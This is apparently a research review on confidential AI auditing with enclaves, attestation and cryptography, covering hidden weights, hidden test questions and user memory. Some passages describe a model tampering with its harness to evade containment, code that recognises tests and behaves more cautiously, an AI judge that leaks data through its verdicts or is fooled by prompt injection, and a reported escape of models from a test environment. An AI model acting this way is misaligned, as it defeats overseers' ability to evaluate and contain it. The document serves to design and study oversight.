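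Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside an attested virtual machine and work there with full privileges. Their system hashes the running application and gives it keys only if the hash passes the check. It also disables the functions that would let the administrator copy the application's memory.

### Rebuilding the software and recording what ran

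A reported hash is useful only to someone who knows what software produced it. Without that knowledge, Trask and colleagues note, outsiders can tell that an enclave is running some fixed piece of software but not which one. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets the same file and therefore the same hash. A timestamp inside the file, or a library whose version the build instructions don't specify, can change the hash. If the build is reproducible, each party can compile the source and compare hashes itself or rely on someone else to do so, and a single honest person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substitution.

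Few companies publish everything outsiders need to check what is running. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software images for Private Cloud Compute but only part of the source and build process, while Google's Private AI Compute and Anthropic's design have neither public source nor public binaries. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders also cannot reproduce individual builds of the operating system in Google's pilot, because the build process takes private signing keys as an input.

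The processor's own firmware is also closed. Trask and colleagues accept this because everyone who uses the chip gets the same firmware, which makes it a poor way to attack a particular customer. That argument does not apply to a developer's secret inference code, which the developer could change for a single audit.

Even with reproducible builds, a host can run the reviewed version for the auditor and another version for everyone else. A transparency log makes this harder. The operator publishes the hash of every version in a public list that it can extend but not rewrite unnoticed, and users' software rejects any enclave whose hash is missing. A version made for one victim would then have to appear in the list. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, adds that if the log also keeps the attestations, people can later establish what ran on a given day. An auditor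 would need such a record if a developer disputed the audit's results.

### Who may act as verifier

Bursell says the service that checks the report may belong to a third party or to the user. Trask and colleagues want every participant to verify the report independently, but their own pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify it.

*OpenPcc* sets a less demanding condition, called separation of trust, which requires that the company running the service not be the one that vouches for it. In its prototype, the hardware evidence traces to Intel for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU, regardless of who operates the service. *OpenPcc* objects to Apple's and Google's services on this basis, although its comparison table credits Google's with meeting the condition.

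Even in the prototype, users depend heavily on Intel, which both makes the processor and verifies the evidence from it. Intel's service also supplies the nonce, so users cannot issue their own challenge and must rely on the token expiring after about five minutes to keep it fresh. This is acceptable for everyday questions to an assistant, but for a single high-value audit, the developer and the auditor could check the original reports themselves with little extra effort.

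### When the attested software is flawed

An incident in November 2026 showed that a correct measurement is little evidence of the software's quality. NEAR AI sells access to models that run in enclaves. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served the models, and ran code on one of the company's inference servers. On 8 November the intruder could have observed users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had reached stored conversations or uploaded files from its chat service.

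Miller traces the attack to two faults. SGLang has an administrative function for updating weights that can turn incoming data into running code. It should require a password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. The second fault, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests reach SGLang's administrative functions. The configuration was public, and a small company called teemoon had been reviewing NEAR AI's software for months. Its reviewers noted the missing password in August but missed both steps the attacker used.

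Reviewers also missed a weakness in Venice, a service that resells models running in enclaves. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had covered the affected code. The key for encrypting the model's answers was sent outside the encrypted part of each request, where Venice's server rewrote it, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Users therefore have to check both the key that encrypts their question and the key that encrypts the answer.

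Publishing code makes it possible to find such flaws, but someone still has to examine the code closely. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying several of these services. An audit that loads real users' memories would first need its own security review, particularly of any function that accepts outside data.

Attestation can also fail through neglect. At Phala, another provider, attackers breached a server running in a developer bypass mode, which left the enclave's protection unused. Miller believes proper use of the enclave would have stopped the attack.

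### Changes after loading

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help contain highly capable models during tests of skills such as hacking. If a model tried to alter its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the software that runs it and connects it to tools), they expect the enclave's hash would stop matching and the instance would halt at once.

This would work for some kinds of tampering. A system can check each disk block against a measured hash when reading it, so an altered file would fail to load. If a model altered the software image, the measurement would change at the next launch. But if a model found a flaw and changed its harness in memory, a new report would still contain the same launch measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that attestation of the starting state gives no information about the running state. *PS-UIE* (2026), a design for protecting running virtual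 machines, makes the same point about programs and kernel modules that load after launch. Trask and colleagues themselves give the example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the enclave has issued its hash.

A mismatch stops an enclave only if some component keeps checking for one and has the power to shut the enclave down.

Several designs add checks while the system is running. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* repeats attestation about every 72 minutes with a new nonce. This leaves long gaps, and if the report contains only launch measurements, it would still miss changes in memory. *PDRIMA* (2025), built for Arm's TrustZone enclaves, rehashes running programs at set intervals, but only the parts that should never change, so it could miss tampering with working data. *PS-UIE* would assign the checks to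 a component with higher privileges than the software being checked. These measures would probably suffice for a test of how memory affects everyday advice, but they are much less reassuring in a test of hacking, where the model may be good at finding flaws that would let it evade them.

Weights and user memory normally enter the enclave after launch, so the launch measurement does not cover them. The measured program can hash the weights when they arrive, list that hash in a document, and put the document's own hash in the attestation report's reserved field. The auditor could then confirm that the same weights produced all 120,000 responses, but not that the developer uses those weights in its public product.

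### Genuine hardware in the wrong hands

A valid report shows that a chip is genuine, but not who has the machine or where it is. This matters because chip makers do not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. An attacker who extracted a signing key from a chip could forge reports, and Pogorelec notes that a signature is valid whether the key is stolen or in proper use. AMD also lets cloud companies sign reports with a key whose certificate omits the chip's identifier, so the verifier cannot check the chip against a list of approved machines.

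*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes combining the enclave's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module, a standard security component that records how a machine started, as evidence that the enclave is running in a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) would add an organisation's endorsement to the chip maker's certificate. Both ideas suit a developer that wants its weights to stay in reputable data centres, but they help an auditor less when the developer owns the data centre.

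An attacker can also relay a verifier's challenge to a different, legitimate machine and return that machine's valid report. Encrypting data to the key in the report limits the damage, because only the machine that produced the report can decrypt it. *PRA-TLS* (2026) detects the relay. The component that produces the report and the application that uses it each derive a key specific to their machine, and if the keys differ, the application cannot decrypt the nonce.

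### What each party checks before sending anything

The developer, the users and the auditor all need the checks in the worked example. Each also has to read the attested program, or have someone competent read it, with different questions in mind from the others.

| Party | What it is about to release | What it should confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The key to the weights | The program cannot write out the weights; no administrator can log in; the machine is in an approved place |
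| User | The key to their memory | The program deletes the memory afterwards and saves no test questions to it; no other party can read individual answers without permission |
| Auditor | The test questions | The inference code cannot copy the questions out; the weights match a hash that the developer committed to beforehand |

The developer and the auditor can employ specialists for this work. Most of the 300 users could not rebuild a kernel or judge a container, so an app would have to check the reports for them, as *OpenPcc*'s client does. The users would then be trusting whoever wrote the app and chose the hashes it accepts. If the developer did this, attestation would give users little independent protection from the developer, so it would be better for an organisation acting for the users to do it.

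## Proposed designs for tests on hidden weights with hidden questions

Before releasing a secret into an enclave, each party has to know what the attested program will do with it. This is straightforward when everyone can read the program. But a developer may regard its inference code as a trade secret, and an auditor may want to hide how it scores answers. Each side then has to approve code it cannot fully read.

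### Two customers in one enclave

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect a customer from a cloud company. Trask and colleagues point out that this design does not protect two customers from each other. A lone customer chooses the program that runs in the enclave and has no reason to fear it. In an audit, the developer and the auditor share the enclave, and a program that one of them supplies could copy out the other's secrets.

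Two parties can avoid this by agreeing on a public program. Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with the millionaires' problem, a cryptography puzzle in which two people want to learn who has more money without revealing their balances. One starts an enclave running an open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the program's hash and then send their balances.

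Only the numbers are secret in that puzzle, but in an AI test the code may be secret too, because inference code can reveal a model's architecture and scoring code can reveal what the auditor is looking for.

### TRUCE and the fixed score

An early design, *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), mostly avoided the problem by keeping the scoring simple. Its purpose was to stop test questions from leaking into training data. The paper cites a survey estimating that researchers had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 just by using the models. The platform offers five ways to run a test, one of which uses an enclave. The other four rely on trusting the model's owner, the questions' owner or a third party, or on cryptography.

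In the enclave version, the two owners encrypt the model and the questions to the enclave's public key. For an architecture M with weights w, questions x₁ to xₜ and correct answers l₁ to lₜ, the enclave computes

accuracy = (1/t) Σ zᵢ, where zᵢ = 1 if M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ and 0 otherwise.

The result goes to a public leaderboard. The scoring formula is so simple that the auditor has little code to hide. It can score multiple-choice questions, but it can't judge whether personal advice is too flattering. The enclave can also hide the model's architecture, in which case the owner of the questions again has to rely on code it cannot read.

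Rajore and colleagues tested the platform on NVIDIA H100s with public models and datasets, so the experiments put no real secrets at risk, but they showed that the enclave added little delay. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 0.0535 seconds per question in confidential mode and 0.0530 seconds without it.

### Attestable Audits and the public log

An audit is of limited use if the developer can submit one model for testing and serve another to the public. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with a protocol in three steps:

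1. **Preparation.** The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which can compress it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave signs a statement that the compressed model, identified by its hash, came from the original. This statement goes into a public log.
2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave receives the model from the developer, and the questions and audit code from the auditor, who has agreed them with a regulator. It runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated area that keeps the code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and releases one combined result. Another signed statement links the hashes of the model, code and questions to that result.
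3. **Use.** The developer loads its model into an enclave that serves the public. This enclave compares the model's hash with the log and refuses to run if they differ. It also signs each answer, so that users can check that the answer came from a model with the published result.

The developer never reads the audit code, so it has to rely on the regulator's approval, the sandbox and the limit of one result.

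The third step provides evidence that the product uses the tested weights, which attestation of a single test cannot do. It works only if the developer serves the product from enclaves, and it fits poorly with assistants that remember their users. Schnabl and colleagues require every session to start with blank memory, so that no trace of one user's prompts remains for the next user. User memory would have to enter each session as a new encrypted input, and the published result would still describe the model without that memory.

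The prototype ran a compressed Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model. The log can prove that a compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so auditing the compressed version is a poor substitute when the full model would fit in the enclave.

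The prototype was also slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary CPU without an enclave. Most of the expense comes from the lack of a GPU, and Rajore and colleagues had already shown that a confidential GPU avoids it for models of this size.

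Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can later choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. But this gives attackers more places to steal the weights and questions, because breaking one enclave is enough to leak them. The design suits audits where a forged result would do more harm than a leak.

### Approving code with parts blacked out

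Trask and colleagues propose a way to check secret code without reading all of it. Even valuable model code consists of elementary operations from public software libraries, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, which reveal nothing. The developer shows the auditor most of its code and blacks out the sensitive lines. A tool, syft-restrict, then checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data over a network. The auditor can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way.

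The procedure runs on PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined. One party starts and pays for the enclave but gets no special power except to switch it off. Each side can upload a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code without seeing the real one. Both then upload their real material and inspect each other's partly redacted code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved, and they decide beforehand whether one or both will receive the results. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, academic research has largely overlooked practical problems such as writing software for objects the programmer cannot see.

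The argument for an allow-list's security is that if no permitted function can send data out, no combination of them can either. This prevents direct copying, but the developer's hidden code still determines the answers, so it could encode a question in the wording of an answer if the developer receives any of the results. The code could also detect test-like questions and answer them more cautiously, using only permitted arithmetic. An allow-list is therefore better at keeping questions secret than at preventing cheating. To guard against cheating, the auditor would also need evidence that the same inference code serves the public, which Schnabl and colleagues' third step could provide if the log recorded that code's hash.

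Existing software may not fit the list. In Google's pilot, Gemini depended on proprietary functions, and the team judged that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. Some of the code therefore went unchecked, which the auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), knew and accepted.

Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. A 2024 trial by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic is consistent with this view. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that each side could approve or refuse every computation, and that the test itself, which used a public model and public questions, took under two hours.

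### Looking inside the model

All of these designs test only the model's answers, but some auditors also want to see how it arrives at them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because they increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. An auditor who can alter a model's internal state could suppress that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes.

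Access to the inputs and outputs of a model's layers puts the weights at risk. Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a secret matrix W. An auditor who could record x and Wx for enough different inputs could solve for W with ordinary algebra. An enclave would not prevent this if its program released the recordings.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a "glass-box" architecture to manage the risk. The model runs in an enclave, and the auditor works through a standard Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which provides analytical signals about the model's computations but not its raw parameters. Everything the auditor takes out passes through an egress pipeline, whose controls limit how much of the model anyone could reconstruct. The architecture is meant for questions that ordinary testing answers poorly,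 such as whether a model is suppressing a capability or whether its developer has removed hazardous knowledge.

The paper also describes three deployment topologies, which distribute trust differently so that more developers will agree to take part. Who holds the machine matters because that party is best placed to attack it physically. A neutral operator would keep the machine away from both the developer and the auditor, but everyone would have to trust another organisation.

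The paper considers enclaves themselves ready for production, but says that engineers still have to build and test the instrumentation layer. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has taken a step in this direction with a similar architecture. It would let auditors use four kinds of access:

- recording activations, the intermediate values the model computes;
- steering, which means changing those values to see how the answers change;
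- tracking which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token;
- measuring gradients, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a demonstration on the enclave platform of their company, Tinfoil. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs, using an open-source tool to record its activations. The confidential mode made this about a third slower. The demonstration shows that the method works at this scale, but because the model's weights are public, it doesn't show that a developer would trust the method with private weights. The tool also provides fewer kinds of access than the design calls for. According to *vLLM-Lens*, it works only with the residual stream, the running set of values that each layer reads and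 adds to. The other kinds of access would probably need more software, which the developer would also have to approve.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes replacing general-purpose enclaves with a purpose-built device that would assure each side that the other will learn only the final result. Combined with checks on training, the device could also prove that a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during that training. This would take far longer to arrange than a test on existing GPUs, because someone would have to design and manufacture the device and persuade developers to install it.

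### A language model as the auditor

Many audits need someone to make a judgement, such as whether an answer is dangerous or whether a company's records show a forbidden practice. In most tests, that person reads the private material. *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 proposal with working code, instead uses an open-source language model inside an enclave to make the judgement. Both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, each step of the computation, the instructions to the model, and the outputs. They then send in their data, and the enclave releases only what the plan allows, which can be as little as one yes or no.

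In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of their own chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of the conversations is about work. The enclave checks that the question is within the agreed limits and has the model sort the messages. It then releases only totals that meet a minimum group size of three. In the hypothetical audit of 300 users, a model in the enclave could likewise mark each of the 120,000 responses as pass or fail, so that no person would have to read answers that reflect someone's memories.

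The proposal also describes how a company could search stored conversations for a pattern of misuse across many messages without being free to read them all. The company would encrypt its logs with a key that only the enclave can use, and customers would agree in advance on what the company may look for. This would protect customers less than deleting the logs.

A commenter on the post objected that parties could too easily tamper with the data they submit. This is a serious weakness because an enclave can prove what a program did with its inputs, but not whether the inputs are genuine. A company could also leave out incriminating logs. The commenter suggested connecting the enclave to the company's data centre so that it could make many queries itself. That would make selective submission harder, but the company would still control the systems that answer the queries.

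The post's plan for recurring audits is a better remedy. A human evaluator with broad access to the company first works out which questions matter and connects the enclave to the live systems, then returns later to check that the connection is still in place and that nothing important bypasses it. The result then depends partly on trusting the evaluator, although the enclave was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

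The judge may also be unreliable or biased. Because the model is public, a dishonest party can experiment on its own copy until it finds text that reliably misleads the judge, an attack known as prompt injection. The post suggests naming several models in the plan and letting the enclave choose one at random, so an attack has to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own secret filter to catch manipulated text, provided the filter has read-only access and can return very little information.

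A secret judge would be harder to fool, as the same commenter noted, but the other party would have to trust a model it cannot inspect. Such a model could smuggle out information through its verdicts, for example by raising a false alarm only when it detects that a company is using a certain training technique. The commenter thought this might be tolerable because each verdict carries so little information, and proposed a majority vote among five models from auditing firms in five countries. If each model independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.9%. But models trained on similar text can share blind spots, so a vote protects better against collusion than against a common bias.

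The post proposes appeals to correct wrong verdicts. A party that the judge has flagged can correct an error in its data or submit a second question whose answer would clear it, and the enclave evaluates both under the signed rules. A public record of every attempt would expose anyone who keeps resubmitting small changes until one passes. The post claims that this can resolve basically any dispute, which is too optimistic. When the judge misses a violation, nobody has a reason to appeal, because the party with the evidence benefits from the mistake. The post suggests making the judge oversensitive and letting appeals clear the false alarms, but this helps only with violations the judge can recognise.

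The prototype runs sample plans from start to finish in a real enclave, but it isn't ready for private data. Anyone can sign in as either party and see what both have submitted, and no real opponent has tried to break it.

### What the designs have in common

| Design | Who supplies what | Who approves the code | What leaves the enclave | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUCE, 2024 | Model owner: the model. Dataset owner: questions and correct answers | Both owners agree to each run | Test results, for a public leaderboard | A platform tested with public models |
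| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Developer: the model. Auditor: questions and audit code | Auditor and regulator | One combined result, with signed hashes | A CPU prototype with a small public model |
| Redacted code, 2026 | Developer: weights and inference code. Auditor: questions and scoring code | Both, with sensitive lines hidden | Results, to one or both parties | Software used in Google's pilot, where some code went unchecked |
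| Glass box, 2026 | Developer: the model. Auditor: tests of its internals | Not settled; the interface limits what tests can do | Filtered signals about the model's computations | A design, and a related demonstration with a public model |
| Auditor in a box, 2026 | One party: private records. The other: questions about them | Both sign the plan | As little as one yes or no | A prototype without secure sign-in |

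Only the auditor-in-a-box design takes a user's private messages as an input. In the other designs, two organisations supply all the secret inputs, and the people whose memories shape an assistant's answers have no part in approving anything.

Policy groups have begun to recommend enclaves, mostly for the developer's benefit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports on a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts with funding from Google. The paper lists enclaves among the technical defences against model theft and accidental exposure, and it makes the developer responsible for providing them. None of its seven risk categories covers a developer learning an auditor's questions, although Bucknall and colleagues had complained a year earlier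 that research on access was neglecting the evaluators' side.

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to leading models. They recommend that developers and auditors adopt common terms, such as the three levels of access that Charnock and colleagues defined. They also want shared rules for granting, monitoring and ending access, with regular revisions to those rules as real incidents show which risks matter. An auditor would ask for no more access than a test requires.

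Scientists, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 gave more weight to mutual secrecy. They described the ideal as infrastructure that hides the parameters from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. They considered secure methods possible in principle, but said that people still had to decide which evaluations need which level of access and do the engineering.

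### Cryptography in place of trusted hardware

Every enclave design assumes that the chip maker can be trusted and that nobody breaks into the chip. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers it unclear whether these assumptions are acceptable for governing AI. Cryptographic methods can replace them with mathematical assumptions, but these methods have drawbacks.

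Secure multi-party computation lets the developer and the auditor calculate a result together while each keeps its secret on its own machine. In a simple version, the auditor splits a number x from a question into two random-looking shares, with x = x₁ + x₂, keeps x₁ and sends x₂ to the developer. The developer splits a weight w in the same way, keeps w₂ and sends w₁. Adding is easy, since each side adds the shares it holds. Multiplying is harder:

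x · w = x₁w₁ + x₁w₂ + x₂w₁ + x₂w₂

The auditor can compute the first term and the developer can compute the last, but the middle terms combine shares that different parties hold. So the two machines have to exchange disguised messages to calculate those terms, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

Rajore and colleagues measured the overhead with a system called EzPC. Llama 2 took 12.3 seconds per question, about 230 times as long as in the enclave, and the two machines exchanged about 39 GB for each one. At those rates, the 120,000 responses in the hypothetical audit would take 17 days and 4.6 million GB of traffic, compared with less than two hours in an enclave. Real answers would take longer, because the model had to produce only the last word of a passage in the benchmark, and the largest models have over a hundred times as many parameters as the one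 tested. These figures date from 2024 and the methods are improving, but *Auditor in a box* still describes the overhead as potentially prohibitive.

EzPC also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret, and assumes that both will follow the protocol. Its advantage is that neither side has to trust a chip maker or a host. It is a realistic choice for small models, so an auditor could use it to test a small safety filter. BERT, a 2018 language model that can serve as a text classifier, processed 1,821 test sentences at a rate that implies a total of about 40 minutes.

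Homomorphic encryption needs less conversation between the machines. The auditor encrypts a question x and sends it to the developer, who computes on the ciphertext without being able to read it. The scheme guarantees that

Decrypt(Evaluate(f, Encrypt(x))) = f(x),

where f is the model. The weights never leave the developer's servers, and only the auditor can read the answer. For an auditor whose main fear is the host, this is better than an enclave, because even someone who opened the machine would find only encrypted questions. But the calculation is far slower than on ordinary data, and steps other than adding and multiplying usually need approximations, which can change the model's behaviour slightly. The recent work that Schnabl and colleagues cite uses the method with adapters like those that can personalise a model. The basic scheme also gives the auditor no proof that the developer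 used the right model.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that answers came from particular weights without revealing those weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, then supplies a proof with each answer that anyone can check against it. These proofs are stronger evidence than an enclave's attestation because a dishonest developer could not forge one with a stolen chip key. However, they do not hide the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to produce the proofs. They are also slow, and Schnabl and colleagues describe a leading approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own. An auditor could still run the full test in an enclave, then reveal a few questions it no longer needs and ask the developer to prove those answers.

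### Assessors inside the company

The other alternative is an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work at the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In March 2026, one member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

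Both visits were short and narrow. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not question the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would require far more staff than the pilots.

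For questions about a company's conduct, an embedded assessor is a better choice than an enclave. Unlike an enclave, an assessor on site can interview staff, follow up a surprising finding and examine practices that nobody thought to write into a test. The assessor can also check whether the tested weights are the ones in use, which the enclave designs can prove only when the product itself runs in an enclave.

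An assessor is a poor substitute when both sides have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site evaluators may see more trade secrets than remote ones, sometimes by accident, and suggest supervising them, vetting them and limiting what they can take away. Supervision makes it harder for evaluators to hide their test questions, which they would have to run on the developer's computers anyway. If the assessment included real users' memories, the assessor would also be able to read them.

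## Adding the user's memory: a three-party test step by step

In the hypothetical audit, each of the 300 people would have to allow a copy of their user state into an enclave that also holds the developer's weights and the auditor's 200 questions.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys confidential computing for AI agents and finds that protection for lasting memory is much less mature than protection for single questions and answers. Two research systems come closest to what the audit needs. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which runs agents on an AMD enclave and an H100 and keeps their long-term memory in an encrypted log. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a store for a person's emails, messages and documents that enclaves search on the user's behalf. A major AI company is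 considering Opal's techniques for its own memory system.

Both systems protect users from the host, but neither includes an auditor whose questions must stay hidden from the developer. The procedure in the table therefore combines steps from existing designs with new ones, and nobody has run the whole procedure. Several steps come from the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*.

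| Step | What happens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consent | Each user approves a purpose, a list of data and an end date | New; the 2024 trial had only organisations approve |
| 2. Freeze | The serving system makes a read-only copy of the user state | New for live accounts; researchers have done it with test agents |
| 3. Encrypt | The copy travels under a key that only the verified enclave can obtain | Existing key release, applied to memory |
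| 4. Load | Weights, questions and one user's memory enter the enclave | Existing for each input separately; new in combination |
| 5. Run | The model answers every question with the memory and without it | Existing outside enclaves |
| 6. Grade | A second model in the enclave marks each answer | Existing as a prototype; the error check is new |
| 7. Release | Only the approved summary leaves | Existing |
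| 8. Destroy | The enclave wipes its memory and closes | Existing; the single-use key for each user's copy is new |

### What the user agrees to

Users have to consent to a test's purpose, such as measuring whether memory makes personal advice more flattering, rather than to its questions, which would no longer be secret if 300 people saw them. The user's app can turn that consent into conditions on the key: the hash of the program, the parts of the user state the program may load and the date the permission ends. In the 2024 trial, researchers submitted each test with explicit policies on its inputs, outputs and running conditions, so these conditions would extend an existing practice.

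Somebody still has to check that the hidden questions fit the purpose. A model in the enclave could do this before any memory loads, but for 200 questions, having one person read them on the users' behalf, under a duty of confidentiality, would be simpler and more reliable. Users could withdraw only until the enclave adds their answers to the total.

### Writing tests for memories nobody may read

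The auditor has to write tests without knowing whether a user's memory holds ten lines or ten thousand. The parties to a PySyft audit can already share mock versions of their secrets, and invented memories could help the auditor in the same way.

This method has also worked with data about real users. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes how outside researchers studied recommendations on Dailymotion, a French video platform. They wrote their code using mock data, and the company approved it and let it run on real records of the videos it had shown users. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Memory is harder to imitate than these records, because a test may run without errors on invented memories and still miss what matters in real ones.

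Kaviani and colleagues built a generator that could supply more realistic stand-ins. It gives an invented person a daily schedule, then decides when emails, meetings, messages and other events occur. For the timing it uses a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which one event makes others more likely:

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(t) + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − tₖ)

Here λᵢ(t) is the rate of events of type i at time t, μᵢ(t) is their usual rate at that hour, and φᵢⱼ is the extra activity that an earlier event of type j at time tₖ sets off. For example, a meeting can lead to a burst of emails. The generator then plans storylines, and language models write the contents. One simulated year contained 184,000 items, including 49,000 emails and 742 meetings.

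The auditor would have to pass such a history through the developer's own memory software, since an assistant's saved memories differ from the raw material. Kaviani and colleagues also have not yet validated the generator against real user populations. Generating stand-ins from volunteers' memories might address this, but published statistics are a safer starting point. The ICO's *How can PETs help with data protection compliance*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, warns that synthetic data do not inherently keep personal information out of the output.

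The parties can rehearse the entire audit on stand-in memories and read every answer. They then fix the program's hash and run the same program on real memories.

Some tests need to fit the user, because a question about leaving a job reveals little if the user is retired. The auditor could write a template that tells a model in the enclave to find a decision the user is considering and ask whether to go ahead. The completed question would have to be identical in both halves of the test. It would also contain personal information, so even the auditor could not read it.

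### Freezing and loading the memory

Making a copy read-only takes some care, because in some systems reading a memory changes it. In Opal, a question can delay the expiry of the memories it retrieves, while unused ones expire after a set number of operations. Two hundred test questions would therefore change which memories remain, unless these functions were switched off in the test copy. The enclave's clock should also stay fixed at the time of the copy. Otherwise, a question about "last week" would retrieve different memories depending on when the audit ran.

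The half of the test without memory should use the same software with an empty memory store. Turning the memory feature off might also remove instructions that the developer adds whenever memory is on. The average effect of memory, Δ, would then include the effect of those instructions.

Memory held as text is the easiest to load, because the software only has to place it before the question. A larger store needs a search index. The software converts each stored passage mⱼ into a list of numbers E(mⱼ), does the same with the question q, and gives the model the passages whose numbers are most similar to E(q). The audit then needs the developer's conversion model E and search software. In Kaviani and colleagues' tests, the share of questions for which the search found the answer rose by 13 percentage points when they added filters for people, dates and projects without changing the stored data.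 An auditor who rebuilt the index with different software could therefore be testing a different assistant.

Keeping the index on the host's disk also lets the host see which encrypted records the enclave fetches. Kaviani and colleagues warn that this access pattern reveals nearly as much as the text of the question. In an audit, it would put the auditor's secrets at risk as well as the user's. A developer that hosted the machine and already knew what the records contained could work out what each hidden question was about.

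Opal hides the access pattern with oblivious RAM, a technique that reads and rewrites a fixed number of blocks regardless of which record the enclave needs. An audit could use a simpler method: load the user's whole store once and answer all 200 questions from it. For a store of 524,000 entries, Kaviani and colleagues put one full load at 4.51 GiB and one Opal search at 11.6 MiB, not counting background maintenance. A full load would move about twice as much data as 200 searches but need much less new software.

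User state in the form of tuned weights is the hardest to handle because it mixes two owners' secrets. Training fits the correction D = sBA to the user's conversations, so D may reveal something about them. But the dimensions of A and B follow from the design of the developer's model, so D also reveals something about that. One new construction would encrypt D under a key

k = k₁ ⊕ k₂,

where k₁ is a random number from the user, k₂ is one from the developer, and ⊕ combines them bit by bit. The enclave could decrypt the adapter only after both had released their numbers. This would protect the test copy but not any copy the developer kept after training.

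The enclave should also apply the adapter separately, computing Wx + Dx for each input x, where W is the frozen weight matrix and D is the adapter's weight update. If the software stored the merged weights W + D, anyone who obtained them and already had W could recover D by subtraction. Merging would also require a full set of weights for each user, or 300,000 GB for 300 users of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Omega already loads adapters separately and includes their hashes in its attestation, although those adapters come from application developers, not individual users.

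### Tools and linked accounts

A copy of the user state cannot include everything an assistant can reach. A web search can send words from the auditor's question or the user's memory out of the enclave. If the assistant can send email, a test could email a real person. Forough and colleagues place external tools outside the protected boundary and point out that even an attested tool can return harmful or misleading content.

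Omega offers a way to control this. Its agents have no network access of their own, and a more privileged part of the enclave checks each tool call against a policy. For the audit, that policy could redirect all outside calls to a substitute tool that answers from a recorded copy of the user's mailbox or calendar.

Recorded copies work well for searching old emails, but they can't reproduce a live web search, and a simulated payment can only return an invented confirmation. This audit would therefore be better at measuring how memory affects advice than how it affects an agent's actions.

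### Grading answers that may quote the user

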